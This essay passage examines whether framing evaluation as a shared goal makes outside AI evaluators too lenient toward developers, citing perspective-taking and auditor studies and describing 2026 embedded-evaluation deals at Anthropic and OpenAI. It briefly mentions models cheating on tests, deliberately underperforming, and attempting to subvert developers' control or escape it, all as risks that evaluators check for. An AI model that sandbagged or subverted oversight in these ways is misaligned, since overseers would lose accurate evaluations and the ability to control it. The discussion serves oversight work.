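Asking people to consider the other side's point of view, another common way to encourage cooperation, can backfire. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, asked people to divide scarce resources. In one experiment, described in the Program on Negotiation's *When we expect selfish behavior*, the resource was high-quality chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. Some participants considered only how much it would be fair for them to take, while others also considered what would be fair for everyone else. The second group named a smaller share as fair for themselves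 but then took more chips.

Epley and colleagues' explanation is that people who think about their rivals' views come to expect selfishness and try to counter it by being selfish first. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings. An evaluator who sees a developer as an opponent might likewise become more suspicious after considering a report from the developer's side.

*From Glue to Gasoline* (Pierce et al., 2013) found a similar pattern in dishonest behaviour. In competitive settings, taking the other side's perspective made people more likely to use underhand negotiating tactics, deceive a partner and cheat on an anagram task. The researchers propose that perspective taking amplifies the existing relationship, increasing goodwill between partners and rivalry between competitors.

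Both sets of experiments measured what people did, not how much they believed a report. The number of chips someone takes doesn't show how greedy they expected the others to be. "Cooperative" can also mean that people actually gain together, and if it does here, the weaker effect in cooperative settings isn't evidence about the effect of merely stating a shared goal.

One result comes closer to naïve cynicism. Eyal, Steffel and Epley note in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018) that participants in the 2006 competitive negotiations who took their partners' perspective overestimated how selfish those partners would be, compared with participants who didn't, so taking the other side's perspective made their expectations less accurate.

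Eyal and colleagues tested in 25 experiments whether perspective taking makes people better at reading others. The tasks included telling lies from truths, telling fake smiles from real ones and predicting a spouse's preferences. When the researchers described some of the tasks to 336 people, 68 percent expected perspective taking to help. Perspective taking didn't reliably improve accuracy and if anything lowered it, though it sometimes made people more confident. Talking to the other person did improve accuracy.

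Perspective taking did make people less likely to assume that others thought as they did. Eyal and colleagues warn that this doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Spouses often have similar tastes, for example, so someone who stops assuming that their spouse agrees with them may predict the spouse's answers less accurately. Shared-goal framing could likewise reduce suspicion without helping anyone tell an honest report from an inflated one. Perspective taking didn't reliably help with lie detection, the task in these studies closest to that problem.

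No published experiment appears to have tested shared-goal framing directly. Such a test would give readers the same report from the same source, tell only some of them about a shared goal, and measure how much they believed the report.

### When closeness makes a checker lenient

Research on financial auditors suggests how partnership could do harm. In a survey of practising auditors that Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer published in 2007, auditors who identified more strongly with a client were more likely to accept the client's preferred position in a dispute, while those who identified more with their profession were less likely to. The survey doesn't establish which came first, since auditors may come to identify with clients whose accounts deserve trust. But an auditor who accepts a client's position out of loyalty will do so whether the client is right or wrong, which makes the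 auditor more lenient but no better at finding errors.

Later work by Tim Bauer (2015) also linked auditors' stronger identification with a client to greater agreement with that client, and found that reminding auditors of their professional identity weakened the effect. If evaluators react similarly, they should be more wary of a developer that stresses partnership than of an employer that reminds them of their duty to the public.

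METR has described how its relationships with developers affected its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

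METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might leave out weak claims about anyone. But if METR applies a stricter standard to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence is true. Readers can't check this, because they don't know what METR left out. The influence METR describes also comes from needing the companies' cooperation, so it could persist even if METR's staff disliked those companies.

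Personal ties could add to the problem. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic could withdraw its access. These facts give METR reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that it has been. In November 2026, after METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices, METR still publicly disagreed with the company on one important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

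### What evaluators gain from working inside a developer

In 2026, developers began giving evaluators more help and deeper access. Some of this was framing, but the agreements also changed what evaluators could learn and what they could lose by criticising a developer.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published in May, presents evaluation as part of a joint effort to strengthen safety, but most of it is practical advice. OpenAI offers evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models, and access to the models' written reasoning where they need it. It also warns that a score can be too high because the model cheated or saw the answers in training, or too low because the model refused or deliberately underperformed. Checking for these problems, unlike shared-goal framing, helps an evaluator discount a poor test more than a good one.

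The playbook also warns that giving an attacker too large a budget can exaggerate a danger. This is true, but a developer also has an interest in saying so. The playbook sets no terms for redaction or publication, so it does little to change an evaluator's incentives.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR to help close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six can use the company's internal tools on much the same terms as its own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

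Losing its veto over METR's reviews made Anthropic less able to suppress criticism, but didn't make METR's published evidence more complete. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in October, under older terms that let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access and Anthropic had no veto, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

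The deeper access also let METR compare a public statement with a private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August, Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

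Readers who suspected that the public wording leaned towards reassurance would have been right, though it leaned only slightly. An evaluator without access would have had to guess how far it leaned from Anthropic's motives. METR had access, so it could correct the wording by comparing it with the figures, whether or not anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. The public can't repeat the comparison in full, so it now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

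OpenAI announced agreements in November with four outside organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. The agreements differ in ways that affect how much each evaluator can learn and publish.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.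 Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

This last right changes OpenAI's incentives a little, because readers can see when it refuses to confirm a finding. OpenAI might refuse for security reasons, so readers shouldn't assume the worst from a single refusal, but repeated refusals on the same subject would justify a larger discount.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which may be OpenAI's most capable. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

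| Arrangement | What the evaluator gains | Limits on publication | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Testing advice; models' written reasoning where needed | None set | Information, some framing |
| METR at Anthropic | Access like that of the company's own risk teams | No veto; redactions in set categories | Information, and less pressure from a veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months of access to agreed models, records and staff | Redaction of confidential material; staff remarks need confirmation or independent proof | Information, and refusals become visible |
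| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | Redaction of non-public material; nothing on internal-only models | Information |

Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make training safer. The two sides do share a goal, but Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. A good contractor can make a model safer without giving outsiders much reason to trust the developer's reports.

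Critics object that evaluators don't have the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

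Restrictions on conversation matter because talking to the other person improved accuracy in Eyal and colleagues' experiments. An employee may be less candid than a spouse discussing films, especially if the employer knows about the meeting. Still, an evaluator who can ask why a test was cut short will learn more than one who is only told that everyone wants the same thing.

None of these agreements can test the effect of shared-goal framing, because each changes several things at once. If evaluators start to discount OpenAI's results less in 2027, the cause could be better evidence, friendlier relations or fear of losing access.

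### Remedies that don't depend on goodwill

Feedback is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed people short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in an economic game. Participants greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when paid for accurate estimates. Those who learned how every stranger had behaved, including the ones they had chosen not to trust, became less cynical than participants who got feedback only on the strangers they trusted or got none.

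An evaluator could copy this by re-running a random sample of developers' tests, including some whose results it had rejected. Suppose it believes 20 results, of which two are wrong, and doubts 20 others, of which 14 are right. If it checks only the results it believed, it will find two mistakes, both from trusting too much. If it checks ten from each group, it can expect to find one result that it wrongly believed and seven that it wrongly doubted. Unlike framing, these checks would also make an evaluator more suspicious if developers' results turned out to be worse than expected.

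Hiding the source of a result would stop evaluators from reacting to the developer's name, but it would also deprive them of useful information. In the earlier example, a developer reported 96, and the cynical reader's estimate was 2 points lower than the well-informed reader's 92.67. Suppose that half of all reports come from developers, with an average inflation of 2 points, and half from independent laboratories, with none. A well-informed reader who doesn't know the source would subtract 1 point, give the report slightly less weight, and arrive at about 93.2. That is only half a point too high, but an error in that direction makes evaluators more likely to clear a dangerous model. It might be better for evaluators to judge the method before they learn who used it, and then adjust for the source.

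Evaluators and developers can also agree on a protocol before anyone sees a result. If they fix the model version, the number of runs and the elicitation effort, the developer can't report only the best of five runs. This reduces actual bias, so readers don't have to overlook it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a related approach, in which developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would disprove it, whatever anyone thinks of OpenAI's motives.

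Under this approach, the parties may agree on a bad test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't usually make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science, and argues for making the evidence more public. More researchers could then find faults in a test that both parties had accepted. But much of the best evidence is also what developers most want to keep from competitors, as the redactions at Anthropic show.

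In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. Each side states beforehand which results would change its mind, and both publish the outcome. They share the goal of settling a question without having to pretend that their interests are the same. The method is slow, and a developer could refuse any test that might seriously embarrass it. It would suit narrow disputes best, such as how to describe an acceleration just below a factor of two. Anthropic and METR could have settled that question before either saw the figure.
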